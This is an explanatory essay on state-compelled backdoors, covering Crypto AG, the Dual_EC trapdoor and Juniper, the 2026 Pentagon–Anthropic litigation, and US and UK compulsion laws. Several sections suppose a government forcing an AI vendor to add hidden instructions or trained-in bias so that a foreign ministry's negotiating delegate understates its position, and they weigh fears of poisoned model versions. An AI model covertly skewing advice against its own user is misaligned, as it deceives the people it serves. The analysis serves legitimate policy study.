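The owners kept most of Crypto's staff in the dark, which was awkward because some of them were good at their jobs. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, kept repairing weak ciphers for customers who complained. In 1977 the NSA found that it could no longer read Syria's messages, and the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired him. The CIA was furious, since it would have preferred to keep such a man quiet on the payroll. (In 2020 Frutiger gave a Swiss newspaper a different version: he had known about the operation, had cooperated with it, and had left by choice.)

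Wagner then hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered too bright to stay ignorant for long. She and a colleague, Jürg Spörndli, found they could break one of the company's main machines by comparing just 100 characters of enciphered text with the original message. She later designed a cipher so strong that the NSA could not read it, and the company built 50 machines with it before management noticed. It sold those to banks to keep them away from governments. Wagner eventually told a few of the researchers that Crypto was not entirely free to do what it wanted, which they took to be a reference to the German government.

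In 1979 the owners recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, to design weaknesses that were harder to spot and to calm suspicions. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina was convinced that its Crypto equipment had exposed its communications to the British. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler, but that the main cipher machines were unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

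### Hans Bühler and the disclosures

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto's best salesmen, who did not know the machines he sold were rigged. The sources disagree about the reason. Miller writes that Iran was acting belatedly on its suspicions about the equipment. According to Crypto Museum, the Iranians accused Bühler of spying and bribery but never mentioned rigged machines, and the CIA later concluded that they wanted someone to trade for an Iranian under arrest in Switzerland. Iran released him after nine months in return for $1 million, which the BND secretly supplied.

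Crypto dismissed Bühler soon after he came home, and he told the press what he suspected. At least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost at once.

The affair frightened the Germans. They already disliked spying on allies, the company no longer made much money, and a scandal in Europe would have hurt them more than it would have hurt the Americans. In 1993 the BND agreed to sell its half to the CIA for about $17 million, and the shares changed hands in June 1994. A BND officer later claimed that the Americans then altered some of the ciphers so that Germany could no longer read them, although according to the CIA it continued to share the results. The CIA ran the company at a loss until it sold what remained in 2018.

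This was not a complete surprise in 2020. In 1995, the *Baltimore Sun* had described the NSA's dealings with Crypto and named NSA and CIA people at a 1975 meeting. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) that the rigging was old news and only the documents were new. But the documents did settle who owned the company, which customers had argued about for decades without proof.

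### What Switzerland knew

The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation, the GPDel, published its investigation of the affair in November 2020. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) describes a series of missed chances. In 1977 Crypto's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had weaknesses built into its export machines. Government engineers did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982, when they got one from a neighbouring country. They found that its circuits did not match the user documentation, but could neither prove nor rule out tampering. After Bühler's return, the police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could report any manipulation at first hand, and the police closed the case in 1995 without identifying the owners.

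From the autumn of 1993, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information that American and German services owned Crypto and that the company exported weak machines. When the police asked, it said it had no sign that foreign intelligence was behind the company. The service wanted to read the machines' traffic itself, and later did so with American consent. The delegation concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto did, and that no defence minister before 2019 had been told.

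Under Swiss law, a company that helps a foreign intelligence service spy on other states from Swiss soil may be committing a crime. But the delegation found that the law allowed the Swiss service to work with a foreign service in using a Swiss company to gather information about other countries. It criticised keeping the cooperation secret from ministers but did not call the cooperation itself illegal.

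The delegation believes that Crypto never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities. It reasons that, because the company developed and built the machines in Switzerland, officials could inspect them and even influence their design. It concluded that the federal government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers. But buying from a Swiss company did not guarantee security. Between 2002 and 2008, the defence ministry learned that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure equipment to federal agencies. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), SRF identified the manufacturer as Omnisec and found that its buyers included the Swiss secret services and the bank UBS. Crypto Museum reports that the CIA owned Omnisec too.

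### Why customers kept buying

Most customers had decent reasons to trust the company at each step. When they grew suspicious, it always blamed a faulty part, a careless operator or an outdated model, and it often supplied a free or upgraded replacement. Dobson and colleagues note that the replacements were no more secure but usually satisfied the client. A customer who found a real flaw and then received an upgrade had some evidence that the maker was honest, and no easy way to tell that the new cipher was still readable.

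Governments that bought Crypto's products may also have been reassured that other governments used them. Andreas Linde, the Swedish businessman who bought Crypto's international business in 2018, said he had taken comfort from its contracts with foreign governments because he assumed they had tested the products thoroughly.

Some buyers still found a machine worth having if only the Americans could read its messages. When Argentina's navy discovered a weakness in its machines in 1979, it accepted a repair. Crypto Museum reports that what the navy really wanted was the ability to break its neighbours' messages, and a promise that Crypto would not tell them about the flaw. A navy worried mainly about Chile could tolerate a good deal of risk from Washington, at least until Argentina went to war with Britain, an American ally, in 1982.

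Many governments, especially poorer ones, also kept their old machines out of inertia after better encryption became cheap in the 1990s. By contrast, the Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto, and Iraq came to insist on domestic production. Egypt switched to an Austrian supplier, Mils Electronic. The leaked documents describe Mils as under Western control too, though much of its equipment used a method that is unbreakable when used properly.

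Customers' main mistake was to infer too much from Crypto AG being Swiss. Swiss neutrality was a government policy on wars and alliances, so buyers could not learn from it who held the company's shares in Liechtenstein. After 1993, even Switzerland's own intelligence service was not neutral towards the company's customers.

### Dual_EC's hidden relation

Crypto's designs were secret, and its machines were sealed boxes. By the 2000s most encryption was software, and programmers built it from standards that any expert could read. One of those standards included Dual_EC.

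Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers. These come from a generator, a program that holds a secret number, called its *state*, and repeatedly uses it to compute an output and a new state. Some outputs become secret keys. Others travel openly across the network, because many protocols begin with two computers sending each other random numbers. The generator is safe only if nobody can work out its state from an output they can see.

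Dual_EC does its arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point *Q* to itself *n* times gives a new point, *nQ*. This is quick to compute, but someone who knows only *Q* and *nQ* cannot in practice find *n*. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*, as constants. If the current state is *s*, the generator does the following:

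- It computes *sQ*, takes the horizontal coordinate of that point, drops 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the rest.
- It computes *sP* and takes the horizontal coordinate of that point as the next state.

Suppose that whoever chose the constants picked a secret number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. That person can take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, one of which gives the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and the horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next state. A little more output rules out the wrong guesses. The person can then compute every later output, including the ones that become secret keys.

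To everyone else, *P* and *Q* look like two arbitrary points, and finding *d* means solving the problem that nobody can solve in practice. A designer can rule out such a trick by deriving the constants from a public calculation that leaves no room for choice. The NSA, which designed Dual_EC, did not explain where the points came from. NIST, the US standards agency, published Dual_EC in 2006 as one of four approved generators.

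Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the problem in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They took care not to accuse anyone, but said that somebody might know *d* and that users had no way to check. The standard let users generate their own points, but a product needed the official ones to pass the certification that US government buyers require. NIST left Dual_EC in place for six more years. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC and later removed it. Nobody has publicly produced the NSA's *d*, so the evidence that the agency kept it is strong but indirect.

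### The RSA contract and the Juniper intruder

Dual_EC was slow, and a programmer who compared the four generators had little reason to choose it. Many never compared them and simply used the default in BSAFE, a software library from the American company RSA. RSA had made Dual_EC that default in 2004, before NIST approved it. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the preferred generator in BSAFE. The sum was more than a third of what the division responsible had earned in the previous year. RSA denied that it had knowingly put a flawed generator into its products. That may be true, since a company can accept a customer's preferred algorithm without asking why the customer prefers it.

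The NSA shaped a public standard and then paid RSA to make one option the default. It did not own RSA, and no public evidence shows that it gave RSA an order. It needed far fewer accomplices than at Crypto, where executives had to lie to customers and deal with curious engineers for decades. An engineer at RSA could read every line of Dual_EC and find the danger, as Shumow and Ferguson did, but still not be able to tell whether anyone was exploiting it. Dual_EC was also harder for other intelligence services to exploit. Once they learned how Crypto's ciphers worked, they could break them too, and several European countries did, but exploiting Dual_EC requires the number *d*, which the specification does not reveal.

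But anyone who can change the constant can make a *d* of their own. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC in firewalls that also protected private connections between offices. It had replaced the standard's *Q* with its own and said that a second generator scrambled the output before anyone could see it. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, who reverse-engineered the software for *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* in 2012, three years before Juniper noticed. They also found that a programming error had kept the second generator from ever running, so the firewalls sent raw Dual_EC output over the network. An intruder who had chosen the new *Q* to match a secret number could record customers' traffic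 and decrypt it.

Juniper later told members of Congress that a national government was responsible. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders belonged to a Chinese hacking group, and that Juniper had adopted Dual_EC because the Pentagon, a large customer, wanted it. If both reports are right, Juniper adopted Dual_EC because of one government's purchasing power, and a rival government then replaced its *Q*. There is no public evidence that either government used Dual_EC to read a negotiator's messages. Juniper's first repair restored its own old *Q*, and the company did not remove Dual_EC altogether until the following year.

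## The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic and the limits of US compulsion

Juniper reportedly adopted Dual_EC to satisfy the Pentagon. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, publicly refused a Pentagon demand about how the US military could use its models, and then went to court. There is no public sign that anyone asked Anthropic to change what a foreign customer received, but the case shows in unusual detail what the US government can try to force an AI company to do and what happens to a company that refuses.

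### The demand for "any lawful use"

Most of the undisputed facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued without a trial on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. National security users got their own versions, called Claude Gov, in March 2025, and that July the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the company's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

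In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two restrictions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

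Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a threat.

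Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some of them six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to order that boycott.

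Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract and had written the risk assessment, emailed the company about the latest draft, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had acted under two supply chain laws, so what looks like a single decision went before two courts. One law, Section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system or plant malicious functions in it. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days from receiving notice to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both there and in California on 9 March.

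In California, Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March. Parloff's diary of the July hearing, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), calls the designation unprecedented. In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech without first giving it a chance to respond, and that Section 3252 was aimed at covert acts and hacks and did not cover an open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael finished one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The department's own rules assigned that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", but she left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

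The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic favoured more AI regulation.

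Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the decision a "spectacular overreach", Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the majority took key meanings from a dictionary, although Congress's own words about the law describe different threats.

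The two rulings can both stand, at least formally. In September the government told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The government had also reconsidered and reaffirmed the exclusion on 3 June, which led to the second petition described in Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). Its appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold until the Washington court ruled.

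On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

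Refusing was expensive, though Anthropic survived it. Before Lin's injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company because they worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A smaller vendor might have been less able to absorb such harm.

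Anthropic argued in its petition for rehearing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that reading, but it matters to a foreign buyer because a government that could not lawfully order a vendor to tilt a delegate might still threaten to exclude the vendor if it refused. Officials could not plausibly tell a court that they had excluded a company for refusing to deceive Kenya. They would need to give another reason, such as supply risk, and the D.C. Circuit has shown that it will defer to the Pentagon on such reasons.

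Lin's ruling would also help less in a secret dispute, because a vendor that refused a request privately would have much less evidence of retaliation. She counted Anthropic's private objections as protected speech along with its public ones, but her main evidence of retaliation was that the government punished the company after its public criticism and repeatedly referred to that criticism in doing so.

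### The Pentagon's fear of a black box

The Pentagon was a buyer in this dispute, and it worried about its vendor much as a foreign ministry might. Michael warned in his memo that the military would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile company, and that it might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

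Anthropic answered with a declaration from its head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, and the government did not rebut his evidence on the main point. Once Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software but must train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before it goes into use, and Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. The usage terms for the military were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

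The Pentagon's argument changed as this evidence came in. On 17 March Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access had never been the government's true concern. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas similarly suggested at the May hearing setting aside the worry about a "kill switch", because the Pentagon would still be concerned that "The model is unpredictable."

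Lin found that the government had given no reason to think Anthropic would poison anything, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black box model. But she did not find that poisoning was impossible, and she observed that many suppliers of military software could introduce unwanted functions without detection. She also noted that the Pentagon had not explained why its tests would miss a hidden bias, but this was a criticism of its paperwork. Her ruling does not settle the technical question of whether a buyer's tests can find such a bias.

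Her findings imply that if a vendor delivers weights to computers it cannot reach, its government cannot use the vendor to change the delegate's advice on the morning of the talks. The buyer would still be exposed to a bias that the vendor trained in before delivery or introduced with a new version.

Most foreign buyers would not have the Pentagon's arrangement, in which Claude Gov's monitoring could not intervene in an answer and Anthropic could not see the monitoring results. The ordinary commercial version has safeguards that monitor conversations as they happen and sometimes intervene. In 2025, that version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency, and nobody produced evidence of malice. A foreign ministry with an ordinary account is in the same position as the CDC, and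 the episode shows that the vendor can adjust what one customer gets.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth chose the supply chain laws over the Defense Production Act, so no court has had to decide whether his threat to use the Act was lawful. The best guide to that question is *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the day after the February meeting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, but he gives the government's arguments a fair amount of credit.

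The Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president broad authority over private industry for national defence. The Biden administration had used one part of it to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the president give orders to companies in three ways.

- A priority order puts the government at the front of the queue. It gets the product that everyone else gets, only sooner. Officials use this power routinely, including for software.
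- A compelled contract obliges a company to take on work that it would rather refuse.
- An allocation order controls how a company distributes its materials, services or facilities. The president may allocate them "upon such conditions" as seem necessary for national defence. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way in the 1950s.

The allocation power has the broadest wording, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, found that the government had barely used it since the Korean War. He described its language as the kind that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

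The Act is also temporary. Congress has extended it many times, and the extension in force when Hegseth made his threat ran only through September 2026. A Title I order issued now would be valid only if Congress had extended the Act again.

### Dropping terms and forcing retraining

Rozenshtein says Hegseth might have demanded either Claude as it was, without the contract terms that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, or a Claude retrained so that the model itself no longer resisted such uses. The difference matters because the Act does not clearly allow the government to order a product that a company doesn't make. Some agencies believe the Act does allow this, but Baker thinks Congress would have needed to say so plainly. The regulations also let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

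If the government only wanted the terms removed, it could argue that the product stayed the same, since the weights and abilities would not change. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions were part of what it sold, and that it offered nobody a Claude without them. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is decisive, but that the breadth of the allocation power gives the government the stronger case. Ramasamy's later evidence may have helped the government a little more, because the terms are harder to call part of the product if they were purely contractual and Anthropic could not enforce them technically.

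A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could argue that retraining is a service, because the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But the power to compel retraining would be sweeping, and courts have recently been reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague statutes.

The nearest precedents are the Apple cases of 2015 and 2016, in which the FBI wanted Apple's help to get into locked iPhones. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing a passcode. The phone had been used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple objected, arguing in part that making its engineers write code was compelled speech. The FBI then found another way to unlock the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the objection. Meanwhile a magistrate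 judge in New York refused a request for Apple's help with a different phone, writing that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

Those cases arose under the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders to fill gaps in their powers. The Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies, so the government would have a stronger position against an AI company than the FBI had against Apple. Rozenshtein still thinks judges might balk at forcing a company to build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

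Retraining raises the First Amendment question again, in a harder form. If a company's choices about how its model answers are like an editor's choices about what to print, an order to change them makes the company express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some ways of selecting and ranking content by algorithm are protected expression, though several justices doubted how far this protection extends. Nobody knows yet how the ruling applies to training a model.

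Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court if his threat changed Anthropic's behaviour, and quotes Baker's remark that "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage to achieve a result". The threat was not enough in this case, but Rozenshtein notes that other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work too. It isn't clear how many of these companies needed any pressure.

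### An order to skew a foreign buyer's delegate

If American officials wanted the AI delegate of Kenya's trade ministry to understate Kenya's walk-away value, the Defense Production Act would be a poor fit, though it is the obvious power to cite. A priority order speeds up the government's own purchases and does not affect Kenya's contract with its vendor. The government could try to compel a contract for a new service, giving Kenya worse advice, but no vendor offers that service, and by default a vendor can reject an order for something it does not supply.

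A lawyer might argue that the remaining power, allocation, lets the president allocate the vendor's services to Kenya on the condition that Kenya's version carries an extra instruction. That reading is strained, because Congress created the allocation power so that scarce goods could be shared out.

The Act also defines national defence mainly as military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space. Talks over a military base might fit that definition, but talks over a tariff schedule would not.

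The method officials chose to skew the delegate would make a legal difference. Retraining the model to disadvantage Kenya would look like making a new product. Adding a line of hidden instructions would be easier to carry out and easier to defend under the Act, because it is much closer to what vendors do every day and the government could present it as the ordinary service on slightly different terms. The vendor's First Amendment objection might be stronger than Anthropic's would have been, though, because the order would make the vendor deceive its own customer.

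None of the three Title I powers automatically silences the company. The government could classify the contract, which would bind staff with security clearances to secrecy, and Anthropic has held a Top Secret facility clearance. But people would still have to carry out a classified order, and a vendor could challenge it in court under seal. Rozenshtein expects a company in this position to comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order.

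Kenya would have far fewer options. It would probably not know about the order. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, and a foreign ministry would be unlikely to have any either. Suing the vendor for damages might also fail, since the Act protects companies from liability for obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In practice, Kenya's legal protection would depend on whether the vendor chose to challenge the order.

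A president who wanted a delegate tilted secretly would more likely use covert action. American law requires a written presidential finding for this and a report to the congressional intelligence committees. A finding authorises an agency to act but does not oblige a private company to help, so the agency would have to ask for the company's help, as the Army did in New York in 1945. To force a withdrawal, officials can use export controls, which they applied to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

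### Section 702 and the power to read

The US government has a much firmer legal basis for compelling a leak. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets it compel the kind of help that telegraph companies gave SHAMROCK voluntarily.

Section 702 allows the attorney general and the director of national intelligence to authorise collecting foreigners' communications for up to a year at a time. The targets must be people or organisations that officials reasonably believe to be outside the United States. A special court reviews the general rules each year but does not approve individual targets. The government then sends directives to American service providers, which must supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" and keep the collection secret.

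Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to the conduct of US foreign affairs, so a ministry's preparations for talks with Washington would easily qualify. In 2014 the *Washington Post* reported, citing a document leaked by Snowden, that the court had approved a certification covering 193 countries. A company that stores customers' conversations with a hosted model is probably a provider under the law's broad definition, which Congress widened in 2024. No directive for a delegate's conversations is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the provider would have to keep it secret.

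A provider can challenge a directive before the special court. Yahoo did so under a short-lived earlier law and lost in 2008. The government had threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, which the public did not learn until 2014. It is harder for the provider's customers to bring a challenge. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 from lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government was going to intercept their communications. The law also protects providers from being sued for complying.

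Like the Defense Production Act, Section 702 is temporary. The 2024 renewal ran until April 2026. Collection can continue after that date only if Congress extends the law again or if the court approved a certification before the deadline, in which case collection can continue until the certification's year ends.

Section 702 lets the government collect communications, but not order a provider to skew an AI delegate's bargaining. The distinction is somewhat unclear in practice, because a provider may have to change its systems to make collection possible. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had built software to search all its customers' incoming email in response to a classified US demand. Similarly, the government might try to make an AI vendor keep conversations that it would normally delete. But any such assistance has to serve the collection of information, and a hidden instruction to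 understate Kenya's walk-away value collects none. In Britain, by contrast, ministers can legally order a company to change its product, and they have used this power against Apple.

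## Britain's secret order to Apple

A *technical capability notice* is an order from a British minister that requires a company to build or keep the means to hand over its customers' communications. Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, which Parliament strengthened in 2024, provides the power. Britain gave Apple such a notice, reportedly in January 2025, over a form of encrypted storage that Apple could not open.

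### What a notice can require

Even with a notice in place, officials need a warrant or similar authorisation to read anything. The notice ensures that the company can comply when one arrives. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) explains that an obligation to remove encryption usually means keeping the ability to remove it on demand. The obligation covers only encryption that the company or its contractor applied, and only where removing it is reasonably practicable.

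The home secretary normally decides whether to give a notice. She must first consult the company, weigh the cost and technical feasibility, and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, must then approve her decision. The commissioner reviews her reasoning much as a court would and does not decide the matter afresh.

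She can impose only obligations listed in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*. For interception, a company may have to deliver communications within one working day of receiving a warrant, in near real time where practicable. It may also need the capacity to intercept the communications of up to one in 10,000 of its British users at once.

Neither the company nor its staff may disclose the notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission. Part 9 of the Act also lets ministers give notices to companies outside Britain and require them to act abroad. British courts can enforce a notice against a foreign company if it concerns interception or communications data (records such as who contacted whom, and when), but not if it concerns hacking into equipment.

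A company that objects can refer the notice back to the minister, who must consult a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner and can confirm the notice only with the chief commissioner's approval. The company need not comply during this review, but since 2024 it may not make changes that would reduce its ability to help. The 2024 amendments also let ministers require some companies to report such changes in advance, and made notices lapse after two years unless a minister renews them. The company can also go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, partly in secret.

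### The dispute over encrypted backups

Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud storage only on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the contents even if it receives a valid warrant.

On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the home secretary had ordered Apple to provide a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material. Later that month Apple withdrew the encryption feature in Britain, saying that "we have never built a backdoor or master key". As The Record pointed out, the law would have stopped Apple from telling customers that such an order was the reason for the withdrawal.

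Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, suggests that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature, since it could then open British customers' storage again. But that would not have fully satisfied the first order if the *Post* was right that Britain also wanted access in other countries. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that a court filing later confirmed the order would have covered iCloud customers worldwide.

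Apple challenged the order. To keep the challenge secret, the Home Office asked the tribunal not to list the hearing publicly, even without the parties' names. The judges refused, calling a wholly secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step". On 7 April, Singh and Johnson (2025) named the parties in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* and revealed that the case concerned technical capability notices, but did not confirm that Apple had received one.

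The US government objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote in February 2025 that forcing a company to create a back door to Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump said he had told the British "you can't do this" and compared the demand to something "you hear about with China". In July a British official told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data.

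But the *Financial Times* reported on 1 October that the British government had issued a new order in September. Two senior British figures told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing the government to rescind it. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new order as covering only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

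On 19 November 2026, the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. She had argued that even confirming this would damage national security, and that officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied that the notice existed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised press briefings about it. The judges also noted that anyone could find out whether the notice existed by asking Google's chatbot.

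The contents of the notice remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds, including whether the power covers interception outside Britain and whether ministers can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If the *Financial Times* has the date right, the narrower order will lapse in September 2027 unless a minister renews it.

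### Whether the Act covers a negotiating agent

A British vendor that hosts an AI delegate would probably count as a telecommunications operator. The Act's definition covers services that help people create, manage or store communications sent over a network. A communication can pass "between a person and a thing", which seems to cover a diplomat typing a question to a model. According to the Home Office's code, the definition applies to web-based email, messaging and cloud services, and Parliament made it broad so that it would suit new technologies. No tribunal is publicly known to have applied the definition to an AI model.

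If Kenya's trade ministry bought from a vendor that controls its system from Britain, the Act would cover the vendor even if it had no British customers. The Act could also cover an American vendor that served people in Britain, though it is unclear whether a notice could reach what Kenyans type in Nairobi. Apple's challenge may settle that. A vendor that only delivers weights for Kenya to run on its own computers looks much less like an operator, and would have no conversations to hand over.

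A notice could therefore help officials obtain leaked information. They would also need an interception warrant, which economic interests can justify only if those interests also bear on national security. A warrant would be easier to justify for talks over a military base than for talks over flower exports.

The regulations give much less support for a skew. A company may have to modify its systems, but only to capture communications and hand them over. The separate schedule on hacking, *Obligations in relation to warrants issued under Part 5 or Chapter 3*, covers interference "for the purpose of obtaining" communications or other information. Neither list includes anything like changing what a service tells its customer. For interception, a company may even have to let auditors check that the integrity of the data is protected as far as reasonably practicable.

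However, section 252 of the same Act gives ministers a much more open-ended power, the *national security notice*. It can require a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to take any specified steps the minister considers necessary for national security, including providing services that help an intelligence agency work more effectively. The company's compliance is "lawful for all purposes". A minister cannot use the notice mainly to get something that requires a surveillance warrant, but giving bad advice to the company's own customer does not normally require one.

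A government lawyer could therefore argue that section 252 allows an order to put a hidden instruction in the Kenyan ministry's delegate. That reading is contestable because British courts are reluctant to interpret general words as permitting serious wrongs. A Judicial Commissioner would also have to accept that deceiving a foreign government was proportionate. No such order is publicly known, but the ban on disclosure also applies to national security notices.

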